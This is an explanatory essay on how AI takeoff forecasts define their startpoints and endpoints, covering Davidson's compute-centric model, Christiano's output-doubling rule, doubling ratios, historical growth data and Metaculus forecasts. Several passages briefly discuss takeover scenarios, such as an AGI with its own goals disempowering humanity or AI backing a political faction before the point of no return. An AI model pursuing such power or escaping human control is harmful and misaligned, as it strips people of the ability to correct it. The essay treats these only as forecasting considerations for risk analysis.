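# How AI takeoff models define takeoff and its startpoint, and why a report must keep its definitions consistent

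## What a takeoff figure measures

In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a stated lower level of capability or impact (the startpoint) to a stated higher one (the endpoint). Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have estimated how long takeoff will last, usually in years. They do not agree on the startpoint or the endpoint, so two forecasters can expect the same future and still publish different figures.

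To interpret the forecast "takeoff takes three years", a reader also needs to know the quantity the forecaster tracked, the startpoint, the endpoint, and whether AI must have caused the change by the end or only be capable of causing it.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures takeoff as the time it takes for the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate to rise from 20% to 100%. The median across its simulations was about three years. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. AI could "readily automate" a task if it can do the task after profitable adjustments that would take under a year if organisations made them a priority, and if enough copies of the AI can run to replace the people doing it. Because the measure counts tasks that AI could automate, whether or not it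 has, the share can reach 100% before anyone has lost a job.

Some of this is lost when other people repeat the number. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes AI going from 20% to 100% of "all human jobs". Davidson's measure counts only cognitive tasks, so it includes a plumber working out what is wrong with the pipe but not turning the wrench. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, describes Davidson's takeoff speed as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems. That period begins about where his measurement ends. Davidson discusses it as a separate question and expects it to last less than a year.

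*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a more recent estimate of 1.5 years from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. This takeoff period begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The estimate assumes that no regulation slows the developers down. We can't tell from the 1.5-year and three-year figures alone which forecaster expects faster progress, because they cover different stretches of progress.

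### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Capability takeoff tracks what AI systems could do, while impact takeoff tracks what AI has actually changed in the world, for example in economic output. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* roughly defines AI's economic impact as significant when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world GDP, and as transformative when AI causes a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, for instance by making the economy grow about ten times as fast.

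The two can come apart in either direction. Suppose capabilities rise quickly, but regulations, safety concerns and other bottlenecks keep advanced AI out of the economy. If those obstacles give way gradually over many decades, impact takeoff is slow even though capability takeoff was fast. Now suppose that more advanced AI faces shorter delays than weaker AI did. The early effects then arrive late and the later effects arrive promptly, so impact takeoff is the faster of the two. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* includes an extreme version, in which regulations block almost all economic impact until an AGI with goals of its own suddenly and forcibly disempowers humanity. (AGI, in his usage, is AI, one system or many, that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.)

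A line of arithmetic covers both cases. Call the wait between AI being able to do something and AI actually doing it the delay. Then:

**impact takeoff = capability takeoff + delay at the endpoint − delay at the startpoint**

Suppose capability takeoff lasts five years. If the world takes eight years to put the weaker AI to use and four years to put the stronger one to use, impact takeoff lasts one year. If the delays are instead two years and twenty years, impact takeoff lasts twenty-three years.

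A forecaster who takes the startpoint from one kind of takeoff and the endpoint from the other can get a negative takeoff time. In the eight-year case, the weaker AI affects the economy three years after the stronger AI is built, so the time from the first event to the second is minus three years. Davidson says that the time from when AI actually adds $10 trillion a year to GDP to when AI could kill everyone if it wanted to is plausibly negative, because of delays in deployment.

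Impact takeoff can also look sudden without any delays. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a forum post, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that other things drive. If the AI part starts at a thousandth of the size of the rest and doubles every year, while the rest stays the same size, total output grows by about 0.1% in the first year and about 34% in the tenth. AI output grows at the same rate throughout, but a person watching only GDP would see very little change for most of the decade.

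Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important than capability takeoff and harder to predict. Forecasting impact requires a forecast of capabilities plus further assumptions about regulation, scarce physical equipment and the work of fitting AI into existing workplaces. His own simulations leave out the lag between developing an AI system and deploying it, so he trusts their capability results more than their impact results. But a forecast of capability takeoff may be harder to check afterwards, because statisticians publish GDP every year and nobody publishes the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate. The *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that its capability measures run "some risk of involving made-up concepts".

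Sarma and colleagues address the problem by mostly reserving "takeoff" for capabilities and calling the economic side "diffusion". They note that fast takeoff combined with slow diffusion particularly worries some people, because progress would happen inside laboratories where outsiders could see little of it.

### The gap and the speed of crossing it

Davidson measures two capability levels on a common scale, the computing power used in training, so that he can estimate the number of years between them. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Developers can make a system more capable by using more operations or better algorithms, so he combines the two into effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If 2025 algorithms achieve ten times as much with each operation as 2020 algorithms did, one FLOP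 in 2025 counts as ten FLOP in 2020. The totals are so large that forecasters count in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten, and write 1e30 for a 1 followed by thirty zeros.

The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute the endpoint AI needs in training than the startpoint AI. The basic equation follows:

**takeoff time = effective FLOP gap ÷ speed of crossing it**

The gap is measured in orders of magnitude and the speed in orders of magnitude per year. The speed is the growth rate of effective compute, which is the product of spending on training, the number of operations a dollar buys, and the efficiency of algorithms. When quantities multiply, their continuous growth rates add, so a forecaster can estimate each rate separately and sum them.

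The *Takeoff speeds report* has a worked example with illustrative numbers. Training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 1e36 FLOP, and training some weaker AI would take 1e30. The gap is a factor of a million, or six orders of magnitude. Spending grows at 30% a year, operations per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%, which makes 110%. These are continuous rates, so after *t* years effective compute has grown by a factor of e^(1.1*t*). Setting that equal to a million gives:

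*t* = ln(1,000,000) ÷ 1.1 ≈ 13.8 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 12.6 years

A continuous rate of 110% means effective compute roughly triples every year. Someone who mistook it for ordinary annual growth and multiplied by 2.1 each year would get 18.6 years.

If only the startpoint moves, from 1e30 to 1e32, the gap shrinks to four orders of magnitude and takeoff shortens to ln(10,000) ÷ 1.1, or about 8.4 years. Takeoff is now a third shorter, but AGI arrives on the same day as before and every training run along the way is the same size. The other 4.2 years now count as time before takeoff.

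The speed in the example is constant, but in reality it would probably vary. The equation uses the average speed between the startpoint and the endpoint, so moving the startpoint can change the speed as well as the gap. If AI increasingly accelerates AI research, the first order of magnitude takes longer than the last, and raising the startpoint removes more time than it would at a constant speed. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, estimate that effective compute in the largest training runs grew by about one order of magnitude a year over the previous decade. They use about 1.3 a year for takeoff, mainly because algorithms would improve faster. At that speed, a gap of about 3.5 orders of magnitude gives the familiar figure of about three years. The slides also include an aggressive case of half a year (a gap of one order of magnitude,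 crossed at two a year) and a conservative case of sixteen years (a gap of eight, crossed at half an order a year).

The equation works only if the startpoint and endpoint each correspond to some amount of training compute, as "AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks" does, at least in principle. Training compute alone doesn't determine whether "the world can run ten billion AGIs", because that also depends on how many chips are available to run the trained systems. Using a given rate of GDP growth as a startpoint or endpoint requires a model of the economy. Davidson built his larger simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, partly to handle definitions like these.

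*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses "effective compute" in a second sense, to mean how much research a stock of chips can do by running trained AI models, rather than the size of a training run. It also reports that estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude across sources. Algorithmic efficiency is one of the three terms in Davidson's speed, so a takeoff figure given to the nearest tenth of a year is more precise than the evidence supports.

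### Years between two levels, or sharpness of growth

Three years, 1.5 years and 12.6 years are all times between two levels. A minister can easily compare three years with the time it takes to pass a law, but each figure depends on which levels somebody chose. Davidson calls his startpoint "fairly arbitrary" and says he knows of no very principled way to specify the startpoint or the endpoint. AI Impacts, a research group, similarly says that the wider literature's criteria for takeoff having occurred are "generally ambiguous".

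The alternative is to measure how sharply growth accelerates. A doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double, and a doubling ratio is one doubling time divided by the next. If world output doubles in eight years and then doubles again in two, the ratio is four. Under steady exponential growth the ratio stays at one, and a high ratio means a sharp acceleration. This measure is less arbitrary because nobody has to decide at what level of output takeoff begins, but it is also more abstract. An economy that doubles in eighty years and then again in twenty also has a ratio of four, but its people have far longer to adjust.

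As a compromise, Davidson also describes the world at fixed times before the endpoint. In his median result, the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every 2.9 years ten years before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks. The doubling time falls to 2.4 years five years before that point, 1.2 years two years before, and 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, one year before. Readers can decide where the acceleration becomes alarming. This approach removes the startpoint but still depends on the endpoint, so it does not help anyone who thinks 100% of cognitive tasks is the wrong endpoint.

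### Why people want the number

People care about takeoff speed mostly because it affects how much time they would have to act. A slower takeoff leaves more time before the point of no return for clear evidence of danger to appear and for more people to start paying attention. It also gives safety researchers longer to study systems that are built and behave like the dangerous ones but are too weak to cause a catastrophe, which Davidson expects to be especially valuable work. A fast takeoff leaves less time for AI progress to spread around the world and makes it more likely that one company or state gains a decisive advantage. The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that a faster takeoff also implies a later arrival of AGI, if the compute needed to train it is held fixed, because weaker systems will have done less to speed up research along the way.

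The time that matters for these purposes may be shorter than the published figure. When he sets out the strongest case for a fast takeoff, Davidson says that AI that could give a clear warning of danger probably comes after his startpoint, and AI that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong probably comes before his endpoint.

Policy calculations also use takeoff figures. In Gan's scenario, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and a regulator lets development run at most 12 months late. The developer therefore has at most 30 months to learn enough about safety to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling. Replacing the 18 months with Davidson's three years would give 48 months, but Davidson's figure covers a different stretch of AI progress.

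### Four families of definition

The definitions in use fall into four families:

- **World output:** takeoff starts when the economy accelerates, and the best-known example is the AI researcher Paul Christiano's rule that in a slow takeoff output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling.
- **Share of tasks:** takeoff runs between two percentages of cognitive work that AI could automate, such as Davidson's 20% and 100%.
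- **Wake-up:** takeoff starts when investors and governments see AI's potential and investment begins to grow faster.
- **Human-level AI or automated AI research:** takeoff starts either when AI matches humans, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, or when it takes over the work of building better AI, as with the coding milestone in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

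## Takeoff defined by doubling times of world output

World output, or gross world product, is the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) uses it in the best-known definition of takeoff speed. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Takeoff is fast if output doubles in one year before any four-year doubling is complete. Christiano also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, and so on.

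Doubling world output in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling it in one year takes 100%. World output has recently grown at about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 24 years. An economy that doubled in four years and then again in one would have quadrupled in five, which still counts as a slow takeoff under Christiano's rule. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a forum post, recommends the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because readers will predictably take "slow takeoff" to mean a long wait for advanced AI.

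The rule classifies possible futures as slow or fast takeoff according to which doubling comes first. It does not specify when takeoff starts or how many years it lasts.

### Christiano's case for using output

Christiano expects incredibly powerful AI to make world output grow much faster. He thinks this is one of the simplest of its many consequences and a good barometer for the others, including large military advantages. The rule also helps forecasters who disagree about what counts as AGI, because they can still agree on whether the economy doubled. In a debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano said economic value was the only general test he had for whether a development was a big deal (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021, *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"*).

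He argues that takeoff will be slow because a worse version of something is easier to build, and a worse version of AGI would have almost as large an impact. So before anyone builds AI that can double world output in a year, somebody will build AI that can make it grow by, say, 50% a year. He expects the weaker AI to come years earlier, rather than months or decades. He thinks this kind of argument has a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

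Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a fast takeoff, rejects the premise about impact. He points out that nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have but far less than a tenth of the effect on the planet. Christiano considers the chimpanzee comparison the best argument for fast takeoff, but a weak one, because evolution did not select chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas AI developers will try to make even their early systems useful. Yudkowsky replies that evolution still got from something like a chimpanzee to a human with a fairly small change, so small changes can have enormous results.

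Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree in a similar way about AI that improves itself. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at self-improvement to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 more on average and keeps growing if each produces 1.001.

Nobody has to settle this to use the definition. If Yudkowsky is right, takeoff is fast under Christiano's rule.

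### Doubling ratios

In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson quantifies the rule using doubling ratios. He calls takeoff fast if the ratio is four or more and slow if it is two or less, and does not name the range in between. He set these thresholds with Christiano's 2017 forecast of ratios of about two in mind.

Davidson illustrates this with doubling times of 24, 8, 2 and 1 years. Suppose output starts at 1 and grows at a steady rate within each doubling:

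| Doubling time | Years covered | Output at the end | Growth per year | Doubling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 years | 0 to 24 | 2 | 2.9% | |
| 8 years | 24 to 32 | 4 | 9.1% | 24 ÷ 8 = 3 |
| 2 years | 32 to 34 | 8 | 41% | 8 ÷ 2 = 4 |
| 1 year | 34 to 35 | 16 | 100% | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 |

One of the ratios is four, so this is a fast takeoff by Davidson's thresholds.

Under Christiano's rule, takeoff is slow if output doubles over any four-year interval that ends by year 34, when the first one-year doubling begins. Output rises from 2 × 2^(6/8), or about 3.4, in year 30 to 8 in year 34. That is more than a doubling, so takeoff is slow. The eight-before-two version gives the same answer, but only just, because output doubles between years 24 and 32, and the two-year doubling begins in year 32.

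A ratio of exactly four is therefore the most abrupt change that Christiano still counts as slow and the mildest that Davidson counts as fast. If the two-year doubling were missing and the sequence ran 24, 8, 1, the ratio would be eight. Output would have grown by only 41% in the four years before the one-year doubling began, and takeoff would be fast by both standards.

The ratios also depend on where the count begins. If we start counting doublings in year 12 instead of year 0 on the same growth path, the doublings take 16, 5 and 1.5 years, and the ratios are 3.2 and 3.3. Neither ratio reaches four, so the same takeoff no longer counts as fast. Christiano's rule doesn't have this problem because it covers every interval, whenever it starts.

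Davidson's best guess is that a couple of ratios will be three or four during the transition and that later ones will settle slightly below two. Part of this guess could therefore count as fast by his own thresholds and slow by Christiano's rule. He also gives more than a 20% chance to a ratio above eight, and thinks it plausible that every ratio stays below two.

### What the historical record contains

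Davidson calculated past doubling ratios from a data set compiled by David Roodman, a former colleague who modelled economic growth over the past 12,000 years. The last ten are:

| Period | Doubling ratio | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 BC to 1100 | 0.5 | 1,055 years |
| 1100 to 1500 | 2.0 | 539 years |
| 1500 to 1820 | 2.4 | 223 years |
| 1820 to 1870 | 2.7 | 83 years |
| 1870 to 1913 | 2.5 | 33 years |
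| 1913 to 1940 | 1.1 | 31 years |
| 1940 to 1962 | 1.2 | 26 years |
| 1962 to 1977 | 1.7 | 15 years |
| 1977 to 2000 | 0.7 | 23 years |
| 2000 to 2019 | 1.2 | 19 years |

The highest ratios in Davidson's table, which goes back to 5000 BC, are from the industrial revolution, and all are below three. No earlier ratio exceeds 2.3. Since 1913 every ratio has been below two, and the 0.7 for 1977 to 2000 means that growth slowed.

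The periods are not exactly one doubling long. The period from 1820 to 1870, for example, lasts fifty years, but the doubling time given for it is 83 years. The figures seem to be average growth rates converted into doubling times, so they would not show an acceleration within one of the longer periods.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) tested Christiano's rule more directly. The researchers looked for any time when output doubled in some number of years without having already doubled in four times as many. They found two:

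- Between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, and it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less.
- Between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, output doubled in 6,000 years, and there is no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. Agriculture began in this period, around 9000 BC.

They also considered the 300 years after 1300, when output doubled although it had not doubled in the previous 1,200 years. But output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, and it fell between 1100 and 1300, so they treated the later doubling as closer to a recovery than a takeoff.

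Davidson's table starts too late to cover most of the older precedent, so the two searches don't conflict. The evidence for the older precedent is also weaker. AI Impacts judged whether output had doubled in the 24,000 years before 10,000 BC from an estimate that it grew by $0.6 billion in 15,000 years. A doubling needed growth of $1.8 billion, which would take 45,000 years at that pace. There are no economic records from the Stone Age, so such figures depend on guesses about population and output per person. AI Impacts took its data from Wikipedia, which relied mostly on a 1998 reconstruction by the economist J. Bradford DeLong. A May 2020 note on the AI Impacts page also warns that the spreadsheet behind the search is "temporarily wrong".

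Christiano had thought his threshold was more abrupt than any plausible historical precedent. After hearing about AI Impacts' result, he said he had been wrong. He doubts the numbers and suspects that later revisions will make the early accelerations look less abrupt, but he doesn't expect those revisions to make a ratio of four look outlandish.

### Catastrophe before growth

World output may react late to AI progress. Davidson warns that its economic signs may appear only long after someone has developed dangerous capabilities. Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, has a question titled *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* on when world output will first be 25% above its previous peak. In early 2025, the 63 forecasters put this about four years after AGI, as Metaculus defines it, with a range from two years before AGI to fifteen years after.

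A constant delay would be easy to correct for, but Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author for AI Impacts' search, has a stronger objection. He thinks that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from AI capabilities, but perhaps from different ones, and each would have its own delay. Anyone who expects them to happen together has to explain why both the capabilities and the delays would match.

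He gives several ways the point of no return could come first. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers, but it could still be the power behind a political faction. Seizing power might take less time than designing new products and building factories. Rival states might hoard their best systems instead of selling them. AI persuasion tools might also damage public debate so badly that nobody can agree on what to do about the risk.

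Kokotajlo also offered a historical parallel. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and he thinks other peoples had little chance of reversing this. Yet growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. Christiano replied that the acceleration was already well under way by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. On a modern timescale, this would be like an economy doubling in 15 years and then in seven, with observers noticing the acceleration only towards the end. Kokotajlo accepted that the parallel supported him less than he had thought, but he kept his main argument.

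Christiano still expects growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He thinks AI products will have much shorter development cycles than past technologies, so firms could deploy each generation and use it to speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one exists.

Yudkowsky doubts that regulators would let AI speed up growth, and he expects world output to stay on trend until the world abruptly ends. He says a laboratory can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the wait is bureaucracy, so an AI that designs one in an hour would change very little. Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment could all still improve a lot, and that at least some countries would probably build them. He offered to predict that world output will grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, though he pointed out that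 Yudkowsky could not win a bet on this until the world ended.

Kokotajlo's objection weakens the rule more as a guide to danger than as a description of the economy. A government that waited for a four-year doubling before acting might act too late, even if the doubling eventually came. Kokotajlo would instead define a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether there are warning shots, whether people are aware of the risk and whether several groups have powerful AI. He admits that this definition is less precise, but prefers it because it tracks what people care about.

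### Gradual progress that reaches output suddenly

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* raises a different problem, which is that gradual AI progress can show up in GDP suddenly. In a reply to the post, Christiano calculated how fast AI output would have to grow for his rule to classify such a takeoff as fast.

Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. When AI and humans each produce one unit, the total is two. A year later AI produces three units and the total is four, so output has doubled in a year. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced 1/81 of a unit, and the total was about 1.01. If human output stayed flat, the total grew by a factor of 1.98 over those four years, just short of doubling. If human output grew by 3% a year, the factor was about 2.2, so a four-year doubling came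 before the one-year doubling and takeoff is slow.

If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling begins earlier, when AI produces half as much as humans do. Total output has grown by only about 70% over the previous four years, even with 3% annual growth in human output, so takeoff is fast. The dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is close to a tripling of AI output every year. If AI output only doubles every year, takeoff is slow under the rule, no matter how little GDP grew for most of the previous decade.

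Christiano thought that AI output was already more than tripling each year when he wrote the reply. He expected several things to slow this growth. People and AI systems may be complements, producing more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. New computers take time to build, and AI investment can't keep multiplying once it is very large. But AI workers could move into AI research more easily than people can, which would speed up progress. He had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, but almost all of that probability was on futures close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff.

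Another commenter thought complementarity was low enough to ignore, and said he would think slow takeoff likely if he changed his mind about this. So the objection depends on how much AI systems still need people as they improve, which economists could study.

### What counts as output

Real output is measured using a basket of goods. Suppose that half of all spending goes on things AI can make cheaper and the other half on things it can't. If the AI-made goods become ten times cheaper, the basket costs 55% as much as before, and the same money buys 1.8 baskets. If they become ten thousand times cheaper, the same money buys 2.0 baskets. Measured output is nearly the same in both cases, though the second would need far more capable AI.

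In Davidson's economic model, physical equipment limits output in a similar way. If equipment and technology stay fixed, even unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold. He notes that going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might increase GDP by much less than a factor of two.

World output is a defensible measure of economic impact. If AI does nothing to make houses easier to build, people who want houses are not much better off, and the measure should reflect that. But this makes output a poor guide to what AI can do, which is why Davidson emphasises capability measures and reports GDP alongside them.

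The basket used to measure output also affects the answer to Christiano's question. He concedes that takeoff will probably be fast under some plausible measures and slow under others, depending mainly on how AI research is valued relative to other mental work. He thinks a fast takeoff is fairly unlikely if output is valued as "alien accountants" would value it after assessing the long-run worth of everything on Earth. No statistical office publishes output valued this way, so applying the rule takes more judgement than it first seems to.

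Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, avoids the basket of goods by tracking physical technology. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make each calendar year once AI can do all the scientists' intellectual work. She also considers world output important, but says it brings complications her argument doesn't need. Her measure can also lag behind AI. On the fast view she describes, AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months while physical technology hardly changes, and the breakthroughs come later.

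### Years between two growth rates

Because Christiano's rule has no startpoint, it can't tell a planner how many years takeoff will last. Davidson's variant does. He counts the time from 5% growth in world output to 20% growth. He chose 5% because it is well above the recent 3% and would be a good sign that something very unusual was happening, and 20% because he expects people to struggle to keep up at that speed. (He uses a different upper rate elsewhere.)

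Growth counts only if it comes mainly from new technology, which rules out a rebound from a war or a pandemic. In Davidson's data, annual growth last exceeded 5% in 2006, and the five-year average last did so in 1974. A forecaster who accepted any single year above 5% would have dated the start of takeoff to 2006.

Growth rates of 5% and 20% correspond to doubling times of about 14 and 3.8 years, so takeoff under this variant ends at roughly the pace of Christiano's four-year doubling. But the variant can't distinguish some paths that his rule separates. If successive doublings take 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, growth passes 5% in year 24 and 20% in year 32, so takeoff lasts eight years. It also lasts eight years if they take 24, 8 and 1 years, because the two paths differ only after growth passes 20%. Christiano's rule classes the first path as slow and the second as fast.

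Other authors define the AI itself by growth rates. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, an earlier Open Philanthropy study by Davidson, quotes Cotra's definition of transformative AI as AI that drives world output to grow by about 20% to 30% a year. Under that definition, nobody can confirm that transformative AI has arrived until the growth has been measured.

### Growth and forecasts in 2026

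Nothing in the world economy up to 2026 resembles a four-year doubling. The evidence for one comes from models and forecasts.

Roodman's model, fitted to 12,000 years of data, implies that growth will keep accelerating and that within a couple of decades output will be doubling every two to three years. The model depends on the same sparse early estimates as the search for precedents, and growth in recent decades has not followed the accelerating pattern.

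*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) simulates the economy with GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI in which growth speeds up because firms can add AI workers far faster than the human population can grow. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks, which is fast enough for output to double within four years. When the simulation includes investor uncertainty, obstacles to changing jobs and weaker incentives to invest in research, growth is 12% a year once AI can do 40% of tasks. At that rate, output doubles in about six years.

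Potlogea and Ho don't trust the GATE model's dates. Its default settings give 23% growth in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely, and an ideal AI investment of $25 trillion for 2025, about fifty times the headline commitment of $500 billion. Critics point out that GATE doesn't explicitly model robotics or the time new technology takes to spread, while some AI researchers think its projections are too cautious because it leaves out rapid self-improvement in software. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years. Potlogea and Ho conclude that high confidence is a mistake in either direction, which seems fair given how far off the model's investment figure was.

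Forecasters on Metaculus are divided too. In October 2025 they gave a 43% chance of "yes" on WilliamKiely's (2020) question, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles before 2050?* On Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed* (2020), they gave a 58% chance that growth reaches 30% in at least one of the 15 years after human-level AI. Their median date for the first year of 30% growth was 2055, with a range from 2035 to 2123.

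Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018) uses Christiano's exact rule, and forecasters gave a 57% chance that the four-year doubling comes first. The version with eight-year and two-year doublings stood at 61%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 43%, because a four-year doubling can't come first unless it happens at all, and Metaculus schedules both questions to resolve at the start of 2050. The forecasters may be reading the 57% question as conditional on very fast growth happening. The two groups of forecasters also differ, since 222 people answered that question and only 92 answered the other. Anyone who quotes the 57% as the probability of a slow takeoff should say whether it includes the futures in which output never doubles in a year.

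## Takeoff defined by the share of cognitive tasks AI can automate

Davidson's main measure of takeoff is the time from when AI could "readily automate" 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%. It tracks AI capabilities rather than world output because output may stay on trend while AI systems become far more capable. The length of takeoff then depends on how tasks are weighted, how strictly "readily automate" is defined and what percentage marks the start.

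### How much each task counts

Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the formula:

**weight of a task = earnings from time spent on that task ÷ earnings from all work**

Suppose an economy has two workers who work the same hours. A lawyer earns $90,000 and spends a third of her time writing emails, and a clerk earns $30,000 and spends half of his time writing them. Emails account for $30,000 of her pay and $15,000 of his, so their weight is 45,000 ÷ 120,000, or 37.5%. This is lower than their share of hours, about 42%, because the clerk, who spends more time on them, earns less.

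Davidson has very small tasks in mind. Giving medical advice, for example, consists of many subtasks, which may have subtasks of their own, and he counts only those at the lowest level. Otherwise he would have to decide how to count a task that AI can partly do.

The weights stay at their 2020 values because a task's share of GDP tends to fall once machines do it cheaply. With up-to-date weights, AI could take over a large part of the economy and then seem to have automated less of it. But a fixed list leaves out new tasks that people take up later, which can make the measure misleading over a long period. In a forum post with the same title as his report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson says we may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most of them worked in agriculture. On a 1700 list, takeoff would have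 begun long ago and would still be going on. He uses the example to show that machines can take over a large share of work using methods that get nowhere near 100%.

### Performing a task and automating it

AI can readily perform a task even if only one copy can run, but to readily automate the task, enough copies must be able to run to replace everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones. The number of copies needed can also rise as automation proceeds, because people who no longer write emails may spend the time coding, and it then takes more AI to replace them at coding.

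Davidson's definition of AGI only requires that an AI can perform the tasks, so a laboratory could have AGI while the world lacked the chips to automate all cognitive work. He expects this distinction to matter little, and says that counting "perform" instead of "automate" usually changes his results by less than a year. Training an AI takes so much computing power that whoever can train it can also run a huge number of copies. His best guesses are 1e36 FLOP to train AGI with 2020 algorithms and 1e16 FLOP per second to run it, which, with some other assumptions, would allow about ten trillion copies by the time the first one is trained. If training AGI turns out to take little computing power, there could be too few chips to run all the copies needed.

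Spare computing power could make full automation possible before AGI exists, because AI often does better when it has longer to think. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson thinks longer thinking could shrink the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, or possibly more.

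Davidson's definition of "perform" leaves out the cost of running the AI because computing is already cheap. When he wrote, a chip that performed about 1e14 operations per second cost $1 an hour to rent, and a standard estimate for the human brain was 1e15, so matching a brain would cost about $10 an hour. He accepts that high demand could push up the price of chips, and that the first AI to manage a task may be very expensive to run. In that case, he thinks tracking when automation becomes profitable would be more meaningful.

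The word "readily" also affects the length of takeoff. The tasks in a job depend on each other, and companies usually take decades to reorganise work so that a machine can do part of it. Under Davidson's definition they have only a year, so AI may have to be nearly good enough to do the whole job before it can do a fifth of it. This moves the startpoint closer to the endpoint. A forecaster who allowed ten years for reorganisation would put the startpoint earlier and get a longer takeoff from the same technology.

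### What 20% is worth

Davidson equates the startpoint with AI that could readily add about $10 trillion a year to world GDP. World GDP is about $100 trillion, about half of it goes to workers, and $10 trillion is a fifth of that half.

The $10 trillion figure is a rough conversion. It is too high in one way, because many tasks include physical work that AI alone can't do, and too low in another, because AI would probably produce more than the people it replaced and would speed up investment and technical progress. In a toy model by Davidson that leaves out physical equipment, people move to the remaining 80% of tasks and output rises by a factor of at least 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. With unlimited AI on the automated tasks, the factor is 1.25³, or about 1.95. Even the lower factor would add $25 trillion to a $100 trillion economy. A shortage of equipment would reduce these gains, but the $10 trillion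 is still closer to the wages at stake than to a forecast of GDP. The figure also assumes that companies use AI wherever it is profitable.

### Why the count starts at 20%

Davidson rejects 5% as the startpoint because a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could reach it, and 50% because AI might already be transforming the world by then. He chooses 100% as the endpoint because AI could then replace all human cognitive output, and he thinks it very likely that AI could permanently disempower humanity by that point.

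These reasons rule out very low and very high startpoints, but they would support 15% or 30% about as well as 20%. Davidson calls the choice fairly arbitrary, and the effect on the result can be estimated from another of his toy models. In a footnote to the summary that Open Philanthropy published, he supposes that progress speeds up as AI takes over more tasks, so that its speed is inversely proportional to the share still left to people. The time remaining is then proportional to the square of that share. If takeoff from 20% lasts three years, other startpoints give:

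| Startpoint | Share left to people | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 3.8 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.2 |

Lowering the startpoint from 20% to 10% of cognitive tasks adds less than a year to the takeoff, while raising it to 50% removes more than half of the takeoff. Choosing a later startpoint can shorten the takeoff much more than choosing an earlier one lengthens it.

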